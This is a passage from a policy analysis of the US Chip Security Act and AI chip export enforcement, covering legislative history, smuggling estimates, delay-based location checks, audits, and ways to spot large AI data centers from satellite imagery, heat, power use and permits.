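The enforcement powers would begin sooner. Commerce could verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and could keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, in effect a chip registry. Under the 2025 drafts, it could demand information for this only from companies with an export license or other authorization. The June 2026 amendment extends this to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution or export. A reseller or warehouse firm could no longer refuse because somebody else held the license,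 although a foreign company could still refuse in practice.

Commerce would not have to create this registry. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that it should be mandatory because the records would help both current enforcement and the verification of any later treaty. That seems right, because a registry started three years late would lack records of sales from those years. A new secretary with other priorities could also end an optional registry.

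### Into the defense bill

The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. On July 15, 2026, *Tech* (2026), a news report reprinted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, listed it among three chip bills in the manager's amendment, the package of changes that Senate leaders prepare for a bill. The others were the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The report noted significant tech industry opposition to all three and said the administration had not publicly stated its position. Beijing also objected to the plan, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

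The Senate's defense bill was then in trouble for other reasons. Democrats had just voted against opening debate on it because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) recorded that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. The two chambers still had to agree on one text.

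Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and cited a Bloomberg report that the defense package could come out within days. The article described the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the bill apparently still allowed either method after the negotiations.

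Passage looked likely at that point but not certain. The year before, Nvidia had lobbied, with White House backing, to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense package. Even if signed into law, the legislation would leave the details to the Commerce Department.

### What supporters and the industry say

The sponsors' main argument is that the United States should not export advanced chips without some assurance about where they end up. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast focused on keeping the chips away from the Chinese military. Huizenga said the bill would spread the best existing security practices and had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued that the bill would carry out the location-verification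 part of President Trump's AI Action Plan.

Outside Congress, the advocacy group FDD Action argues in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would make existing export controls more effective. Companies that sell location verification have a more direct interest, since a mandate would give them customers. Their claims that the technology is ready deserve about as much caution as chipmakers' claims that it is not.

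The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarized the interview, Foster described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this".

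Foster wants the bill to pass, and he said that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Still, his account fits Nvidia's actions. The company announced Fleet Intelligence three months before the association's objection, and it made the software a requirement for overseas neoclouds about two weeks after Foster's interview. A company would be unlikely to require its customers to do something it believed was technically impossible.

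The two statements can also both be partly true. Delay measurement can fairly be called "untested" across thousands of data centers, but "infeasible" is much harder to defend as a description of the whole bill, because a company could comply through audits, and auditors have long checked physical inventory.

In his written testimony on December 3, Huang took no position on the bill. He said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. His statement was softer than the association's, but it commits Nvidia to little.

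### Would the inspections be random?

Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal experience, points out that the bill requires only "periodic" audits. The word allows random or short-notice visits but does not require them. Rehman argues that a company that knows the date in advance can move incriminating objects off-site.

A company that has smuggled out chips usually needs to fill the empty racks before inspectors arrive, because they are evidence against it. It could borrow GPUs from another site or use replicas, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Suppose a company has sold 1,000 of its 2,000 GPUs and must show 1,000 at each of two buildings. If the audits are a week apart and the auditors only count boxes, it can pass both by trucking the remaining 1,000 from one building to the other.

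Surprise visits would make this harder, but testing the device keys of randomly chosen GPUs would defeat it even on a fixed date. The bill allows Commerce to require such tests. The criticism is a sound warning about what a weak rule might permit, but it does not show that the bill prevents good inspections.

A greater weakness is that audits and timed replies are alternatives. A company subject only to an annual audit could lose its chips the day after the auditor left, and nobody would have to check again for a year. The June amendment explicitly allows Commerce to combine methods for high-risk buyers, which could close this gap.

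### Are the deadlines too long?

If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the original text and the June 2026 amendment would lead to these deadlines:

| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | Not required | July 30, 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | Not required | September 28, 2027 |
| Commerce requires the first mechanisms | June 30, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
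| Commerce completes the first study of stronger mechanisms | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
| Latest date to require mechanisms based on that study | January 1, 2030 | January 1, 2031 |

Rehman thinks these periods are far too long given how quickly AI is advancing, and suspects that the chip industry lobbied for them. The one-year deadline was already in the July 2025 draft, eight months before the Semiconductor Industry Association objected publicly, though the industry could have lobbied privately before then.

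The extra six months matter because the stock of chips is growing quickly. If sales abroad doubled every year, the total number of chips sold would grow by a factor of 2^0.5 in half a year, so about 41 percent more chips would leave without a mandatory check. Some would come under the rule later, when their owners resold them, but smugglers would not submit theirs for checking.

A one-year wait is defensible for delay measurement, because it matches Avellar and Grunewald's estimate for the firmware and because a hurried rule that failed thousands of compliant data centers could discredit the whole method. The wait is much harder to justify for the duty to report, since a seller needs no new technology to tell BIS that its customer's servers have gone missing. Commerce could also start auditing the riskiest buyers within weeks. As Rehman notes, all the deadlines are upper limits, so the bill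 would allow Commerce to act sooner.

A more serious problem is the four-year wait before stronger mechanisms might become mandatory. Chip designs take years to reach the market, and a designer that does not know what Commerce will require may leave the protection out. By January 2031, most of the GPUs on sale today will probably be near the end of their commercial lives.

### Would sales suffer?

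The direct cost of checking is small. Even at the higher estimates, landmark servers and private audits would together cost $37.50 per chip a year, which is about 0.1 percent of the price of a $30,000 GPU and far less than a data center would spend on electricity to power the chip.

The larger risk is that foreign customers will not want chips that report to an American company or agency, and will buy Huawei's instead. This would be a strong objection if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful. Because of Nvidia's own requirement, the bill would also change less for overseas neoclouds than it would have in 2025. It would put Nvidia's American competitors under the same obligation, so a customer who dislikes tracking could not avoid it by switching to AMD.

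The drafters evidently expected this objection. Commerce would assess the competitiveness of foreign chips every year and could waive any of the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. For a waiver, it would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips. The August 2025 draft required only seven days' notice and set looser conditions. The new waiver would be hard to justify over a modest loss of sales, which seems appropriate for such a cheap measure.

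### Related bills

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. During that time, no new license could make a Blackwell GPU in Shenzhen legal, so finding one there would be strong evidence of a violation. An investigator who found an H200 there would still have to check for a license.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would help find chips that no longer respond to any location check. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, but the House still had to approve it. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a program at BIS that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of a credible report within 60 days and update the whistleblower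 every 30 days.

Existing law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, so a $100 million sale could lead to a $200 million fine and a whistleblower reward of $20 million to $60 million. That might persuade a warehouse worker to report seeing someone move serial-number stickers onto replicas. But the reward depends on BIS collecting the fine, and BIS cannot collect from a shell company that has disappeared. The program would be funded by fines, with no new appropriations, and BIS's existing investigators would face a 60-day deadline for every credible tip.

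Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the license would have to be verified before the chip could connect. Under the Chip Security Act, a GPU could keep running even if it failed every location check.

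## What tracking adds to export enforcement

US investigators already find smuggled chips without location checks. Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that indictments and news reports have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. But Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that BIS "has no idea which chips they should be targeting". With location checks, it could at least separate the chips already abroad that are very probably where they belong from those worth investigating.

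### How investigators find diversion today

Investigators use tips, intelligence and visits to buyers, and they also look for orders that make no business sense. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) points to a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Comparing those two figures before the sale would have given reason to question the order.

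Public records provide other leads. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes this. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, reportedly bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Kondi identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found a gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics of more than 200 times that amount, but the gap doesn't identify any particular shipment.

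Even an on-site inspection can miss smuggling if it has a different purpose. Epoch AI cites an order for 2,400 H100s that was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. Nvidia was checking that the equipment was installed properly, and Epoch AI counts the chips among those allegedly smuggled.

### How much smuggling goes unseen

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes directly and send some of the chips to China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. As a rough check, it found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese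 marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI computing power has been diverted to China. The first added up public allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted them for false or exaggerated claims and scaled the result up for schemes that nobody has exposed. Its median was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each sells in a year, with an allowance for buyers who use no middleman. Its median was 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The combined median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

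A third estimate comes from an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy. Epoch AI compares all three by number of chips:

| Source | Year | Median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

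The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its market model from CNAS.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators or journalists have exposed. If they have exposed 100,000 chips, a rate of 10 percent implies a total of 1 million, while a rate of 80 percent implies 125,000. Epoch AI uses roughly that range, with a median of 25 percent. It bases the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to detect than chip smuggling.

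Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents (89 percent) on Epoch AI's list of known cases, so new facts about either company change the total considerably. Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, according to Grunewald, but it hasn't said how many it found there. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the list's total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

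Other reports suggest the opposite. Two people told The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the roughly 157,000 chips in all of Epoch AI's cases combined, though it is unclear how much the two counts overlap.

### From an alert to a blocked sale

Suppose a cloud company in Johor has registered 2,000 GPUs, and 400 of them stop responding to the landmark servers. A response from the wrong place would be stronger evidence of smuggling than no response. If one of the GPUs responded to a landmark server in Hong Kong within 5 ms, it would have to be within 750 km of Hong Kong, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, so it could not be in Johor. But a smuggler has a strong reason to keep stolen GPUs from responding to the servers, so most alerts would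 probably start with missing responses.

Whoever runs the checks would repeat them for several days, check the chip registry for a recorded repair or resale, and then ask the owner. Avellar and Grunewald suggest following up anomalies with a video check or an on-site inspection. The alert makes an on-site inspection more efficient because the inspector can ask to see the 400 unresponsive GPUs by serial number.

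If the owner can't produce the chips, BIS would trace the last documented sale. CNAS expects location data to reveal which exporters and later holders were responsible, but that also requires custody records, because a landmark's measurements don't identify the chip's seller.

A penalty requires more proof, because silence does not establish that anyone sent the GPUs to China, and a case against the seller would need evidence of what it knew. The maximum civil fine would be twice the value of the transaction, or $24 million if the 400 GPUs cost $30,000 each. CNAS estimates that the smuggling cases documented in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

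BIS can block the next sale without waiting for a prosecution. According to Epoch AI, it put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before prosecutors made their allegations public. CNAS proposes a more routine check that would require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China as a condition of importing chips. Under such a rule, BIS could hold up the Johor company's next order over 400 unexplained GPUs, without a conviction. An honest company with a bad network connection might also lose an order, so it would need a quick way to prove its case, such as an inspection.

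Most of the benefit comes from blocking further sales to buyers who divert chips, because BIS would rarely recover the chips already missing. If a buyer diverts 1,000 GPUs a month and BIS stops the sales after two months instead of twelve, 10,000 fewer GPUs reach China. Feldgoise describes the goal of enforcement as disrupting large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

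Tracking helps enforcement only if someone follows up the alerts. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS's annual budget for export enforcement was about $55 million. Better leads would help BIS investigators choose cases, but the agency would still need enough staff to pursue them.

### Silence as evidence

How much a silent chip suggests diversion depends on how many other chips are silent. Let *f* be the share of registered chips that smugglers have diverted, and *a* the share of the remaining chips that are silent for innocent reasons. If every diverted chip goes silent, the share of silent chips that are diverted is

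*f* / (*f* + *a*(1 − *f*)).

For a hypothetical registry of 100,000 chips, this gives:

| Share diverted | Innocent silence | Diverted chips | Other silent chips | Diverted share of silent chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 5,000 | 1,900 | 72% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 500 | 1,990 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 500 | 199 | 72% |

In the first row, an investigator who picks a silent chip at random will usually find a diverted one. In the second, four out of five silent chips will be false leads, even though the location check works as well as before. The third row suggests that if owners promptly reported repairs, resales and outages, the regulator could remove most of the innocent cases from the list. This reporting would improve the leads more than measuring distance more accurately would.

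The regulator can also compare the share of chips that fail to respond across customers. If all 500 diverted GPUs came from one customer that had bought 1,000, about half of that customer's chips would fail to respond, compared with 2 percent elsewhere. A power failure could produce the same pattern for a few days, but the operator could then bring the chips back online, and they would respond.

CNAS hopes that location checks would also provide better data on the scale of smuggling. If *s* is the share of all chips that are silent, and *a* is the share of undiverted chips that are silent for innocent reasons, then the estimated share diverted is *f* = (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). With 2.49 percent of chips silent, the estimate is 0.5 percent if *a* is 2 percent, 1 percent if *a* is 1.5 percent, and zero if *a* is 2.5 percent. A regulator would therefore need to measure innocent silence carefully,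 perhaps at sites it had just inspected, before drawing conclusions about the whole country. The estimate would also leave out diverted chips that still respond because someone has copied their keys.

### The CSET study

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published the most systematic comparison of tracking methods so far. They reviewed five categories of method, one of which, geolocation, has three main types. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable:

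| Method | How it works | Met all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Someone visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | An inspector examines the site remotely | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a record of the chips | No |
| Geolocation by satellite | A receiver calculates its position from GPS signals | No |
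| Geolocation by network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
| Geolocation by signal delay | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes |

Some of the methods that failed on security also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. The team recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. For now, only physical inspections and delay-based checks qualify, so a company could not comply with inventory software alone. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act is more permissive because it would also accept a trusted company's certification that it can account for its chips.

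The CSET team compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. In every scenario, delay-based checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

A result that holds in every scenario does not depend on one lucky choice of inputs, but it can still depend on the range of inputs. Other published figures show how. Take a million chips, of which smugglers have diverted 10,000:

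- A landmark network at Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate, $12.5 million a year, would cost $1,250 per diverted chip if it detected all of them.
- Grunewald's proposed private audits, at $2.5 million a year, would cost about $263 per diverted chip if they detected 95 percent.
- A sparse network at IAPS's 2024 estimate, no more than $270,000 a year, would cost $27 per diverted chip.

With the first two figures, inspections would be much cheaper per diverted chip than delay-based checks. The CSET result therefore implies that its scenarios did not combine such cheap audits with such expensive landmarks, or that inspections found fewer chips in its model. That seems reasonable, since Grunewald's figure is only about $3,000 per inspection. At ten times that price, audits would cost about $2,630 per diverted chip, more than the highest estimate for delay-based checks.

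Chips detected per dollar is also an incomplete measure of usefulness. A landmark can detect that a GPU has stopped answering, and an inspector can then establish whether it is missing, broken or still in its box. Feldgoise said that delay-based checks had "serious limitations" and that inspections would be a useful supplement, especially for follow-up. The study supports using delay measurement for routine checks of many chips, but it gives BIS no reason to cut back on inspections.

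### Diversion that location checks miss

A GPU in a crate can't respond to a landmark server, so a missing response during shipping doesn't trigger an alarm. Suppose that owners have 30 days to complete the first check, and a smuggler intercepts 1,000 GPUs a week on the way from the airport. The smuggler could take more than 4,000 before the first deadline passes. The missed deadlines would then identify the intercepted shipments, which could help prevent further interceptions.

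Location checks can also be correct while a restricted company uses the chip. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The GPUs in those servers could all have passed daily location checks. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes BIS's November 2026 rule as adding scrutiny to sales to third-party data centers. To enforce it, BIS will need contracts, billing records and ownership files.

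Tech Policy Press argues that Congress should focus on this kind of evidence and on tighter oversight of resellers, rather than on tracking hardware. These measures would catch some schemes that location checks cannot, but they work better combined with location checks. A customer can pass a background check and sell its servers months later, and a contract describing a Malaysian data center doesn't prove that the servers are still there.

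A third gap is chips that never entered a registry, including most of the installed base and chips that a designer orders from a foundry under false pretenses. The TSMC chips that ended up with Huawei were not sold as Nvidia or AMD products, so those companies' registries would not have included them. Checks on foundry customers are the relevant defense against such orders.

### Deterrence

Smuggled chips can sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. If a smuggler buys a GPU for $30,000 and sells it for $45,000, the profit is $15,000 before expenses. The maximum civil fine would be $60,000. A company that expected to pay such fines would lose money on average if the chance of a fine were above 25 percent. At a resale price of $60,000, the threshold would be 50 percent.

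Location checks could raise that chance considerably for a server maker or an established cloud company, which also risks losing future supplies and having its executives imprisoned. Tracking would mainly raise a shell company's costs and shorten the time it could keep buying.

Measuring deterrence after the fact would be difficult too. Smuggling increased between 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI attributes this partly to tighter export controls, which made smuggling more profitable. If smuggling fell after tracking began, the cause might be the tracking, recent prosecutions, or legal sales of H200s that reduced demand for smuggled chips.

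### Displacement to other routes

A Chinese company that can no longer buy smuggled GPUs may rent them abroad instead. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, relays figures from the South China Morning Post that put China's remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the November rule, which may reduce that access. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

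For US enforcement, a shift from smuggling to rental would still be a partial gain. Inspectors can visit the building where a rented GPU is kept, and the cloud company can end the contract, but neither is possible once a GPU is in Shenzhen. Stopping 10,000 smuggled GPUs would therefore be worthwhile even if their buyers rented 10,000 others, though it would not reduce China's access to computing power while the rentals lasted.

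Legal purchases are another alternative. Grunewald estimates that mainland China has received about 40,000 H200s since Washington began to permit such sales in December 2025, less than a third as many chips as Megaspeed alone imported. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that access to H200s eases Chinese companies' shortage of computing power in the short term, but does not appear to be changing China's efforts to develop its own AI hardware and software. Better tracking probably wouldn't change those efforts either, and it could strengthen the case for them by making foreign chips harder to get.

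Smugglers could also move to countries or kinds of buyers that the checks do not cover. This is the easiest kind of displacement to prevent, because the United States can apply the same condition to every export of a controlled chip.

### Would better tracking permit more lawful exports?

Some supporters of tracking expect it to increase legal sales. AI Frontiers suggests that location checks could make it easier to sell chips to "swing states", countries that have good relations with both the United States and China but a higher risk of smuggling. CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define security features and exempt chips with those features from new export restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes phasing in such requirements, since delay-based checks could begin soon while more secure mechanisms might need years of research.

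The industry group ITI, whose members include chip and cloud companies, expects the opposite. It argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government mandate would make foreign customers doubt the security and privacy of American technology and push them toward other suppliers. Both effects could occur, for example if Malaysia gets licenses more easily but some of its companies prefer not to use them.

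There is little evidence yet that tracking leads to looser controls. BIS tightened the rules for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries in November 2026, while Nvidia was expanding its tracking software. The exemption in that rule depends on where a company is headquartered and on reporting by the exporter, not on whether the chips pass a location check. A written promise of easier licensing would give foreign buyers a much better reason to cooperate.

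If BIS allows a country to import more chips in exchange for tracking them, the number smuggled could rise even if tracking reduces the percentage smuggled. If a country imports 100,000 chips and 5 percent are smuggled, smugglers get 5,000. If tracking cuts that share to 2 percent and BIS then allows 300,000 chips, smugglers get 6,000. BIS should therefore base any relaxation of export limits on the number of chips it expects to be smuggled as well as the percentage.

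## Finding large AI clusters from imagery, heat and power use

Smuggled or unregistered GPUs don't respond to landmark servers, but they still need a building, electricity and cooling. An outside observer can look for all three without data from the chips or help from their owner. This works best for very large sites. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs uses more electricity than 100,000 American homes, while a cluster of 1,000 is hard to tell apart from a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

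### From chips to megawatts

An H100 uses up to 700 watts. With its share of the server, the network and the cooling, it needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts (kW), so 100,000 of them draw

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 megawatts (MW),

and 1,000 draw 1.4 MW.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates a site's IT power by multiplying the chips' own power by a factor that covers the rest of the computing equipment. Epoch calculates this factor from data sheets for Nvidia chips and uses 1.74, derived from Nvidia's GB200 rack, for other makers' chips. It then multiplies the IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google, or 1.4 for other operators, to add cooling and other overhead. A B200 in a GB200 rack can use about 1.2 kW by itself, so its total is 1.2 × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 2.5 kW at a large cloud company or 1.2 × 1.74 × 1.4 ≈ 2.9 kW at another operator.

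| Number of chips | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 250–290 MW |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 25–29 MW |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 2.5–2.9 MW |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 0.25–0.29 MW |

Although a given number of new chips is therefore easier to find, a given amount of computing power is harder to find, because new chips do much more work per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, or about 2.4 in three years. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW for late 2028. At those ratios, 10 MW supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and would support about 23,000 in late 2028. Even if a method found every site above 10 MW, the amount of computing power that could be hidden at a smaller site would grow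 each year.

### Construction and cooling equipment

Three kinds of satellite image are useful:

| Images | Resolution | How often | What they show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, free | 10 m | About every 5 days | Cleared land, new roofs |
| Commercial | 30 cm or better | On request | Fans, generators, parked cars |
| Commercial thermal | 3.5 m | Up to 20 times a day planned | Warm cooling equipment |

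Clouds can block all three, so the practical interval between usable images may be much longer.

Construction is the earliest sign of a large AI cluster. Epoch AI uses free satellite images to determine when land was cleared and roofs were completed, then buys sharper images to examine the equipment. It looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In China, substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, but the cables coming out of them are still visible.

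Images can also show whether a site is in use. A picture of Meta's data center in Utah shows cars at the entrances and colored streaks from moving fans. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats these as strong evidence that two buildings were running.

Cooling equipment is the best clue to a site's size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents give off about 10 MW of heat, which usually takes an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a large array beside such a small building is unusual. But the United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, and well over 100,000 of the smaller ones have a tower, so an analyst would have to distinguish large arrays on the ground from ordinary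 rooftop towers.

The operator of a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

A few big data centers also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as computers give off more heat per square meter.

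### Heat

Thermal infrared images show which surfaces are warm, by day or night. SatVu, a British company that sells these images, says they have a resolution of 3.5 meters and that a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. Each scene covers 16 square kilometers, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*. That is enough for a large campus, but searching a country the size of Malaysia would take more than 20,000 scenes, so thermal images are better for checking a suspected site than for searching without a lead.

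Thermal images are especially good at showing that a finished building is not yet running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a building in Vineland, New Jersey, where the cooling units were installed but all cold. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but its inference that the building wasn't running is sound, because a running data center has to release its heat somewhere. A cold building could still hold thousands of GPUs that are switched off.

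*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared as particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that data centers may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. Cryptocurrency mines show a similar pattern, and steelworks and chemical plants also run day and night, so an analyst would need to combine the heat pattern with the building's shape and other evidence.

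### Electricity and water

A substation shows roughly how much electricity a site could receive, but not how much it is using. Utility records are better because they can reveal a large, steady load. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while an AI cluster may run at nearly the same level around the clock.

A utility would easily notice such a load at 10 MW, but it could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a university campus. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to exclude. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. At 0.1 MW, the load is similar to that of many shops and telephone exchanges.

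An outsider also needs access to utility records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests obtaining grid data through espionage, or using devices that measure grid activity. An operator with its own power plant would not appear in utility records, though gas turbines are large, hot and visible from above.

Water use is a less reliable sign because it depends on the cooling system. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a 140 MW site that removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 58 liters a second, or 5 million liters a day. A water company would certainly notice this. But OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, uses air-cooled chillers, which need very little water, so low water use does not rule out a large cluster.

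### Permits and supplier records

American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators. The application often lists the number of generators and the power of each, and sometimes includes blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name. Operators often install enough generators to cover the site's peak power, but some of the largest AI data centers now have far fewer, so adding up their generators' capacity would underestimate their peak power. Permits also describe plans, which companies can change, and many countries publish few permits.

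Permits can reveal planned AI clusters. In 2025, a Bloomberg investigation found plans for 39 data centers in the Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai that would use about 115,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs. The operators had named the restricted chips in their permit documents, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. At 1.4 kW each, the GPUs would draw about 160 MW. If they were divided equally, each site would draw about 4 MW, too little to stand out reliably in satellite images.

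The documents did not prove that the GPUs had arrived. *China’s ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul* reports that people familiar with US investigations had not known of the plan and doubted that smugglers could deliver so many chips unnoticed. Their doubts deserve less weight now that Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China is several times the planned purchase.

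*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centers need many specialized components besides AI chips, and suggests using documents from the suppliers of those components to find hidden sites. An order for 30 large chillers is harder to disguise than a crate of GPUs, though the chiller company might reasonably believe that its customer was building a factory.

### Epoch AI's measurements

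Epoch AI runs the best-documented public effort to find and measure AI data centers. It usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or another database, then finds the buildings in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched the county for cleared land and found buildings that looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They came across other data centers, owned by Amazon and Microsoft, while looking for one of Meta's.

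To estimate a site's power, researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans. They convert these measurements into cooling capacity using a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products. At one building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implies about 212 MW by standard conversions.

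That was one of two cases in which Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity, and both estimates were almost exactly right. In the other cases, it could compare the model's estimate only with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model's figure was between 77 and 118 percent of the other. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the reference data. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 140 MW, the true value would then usually be between 100 and 196 MW.

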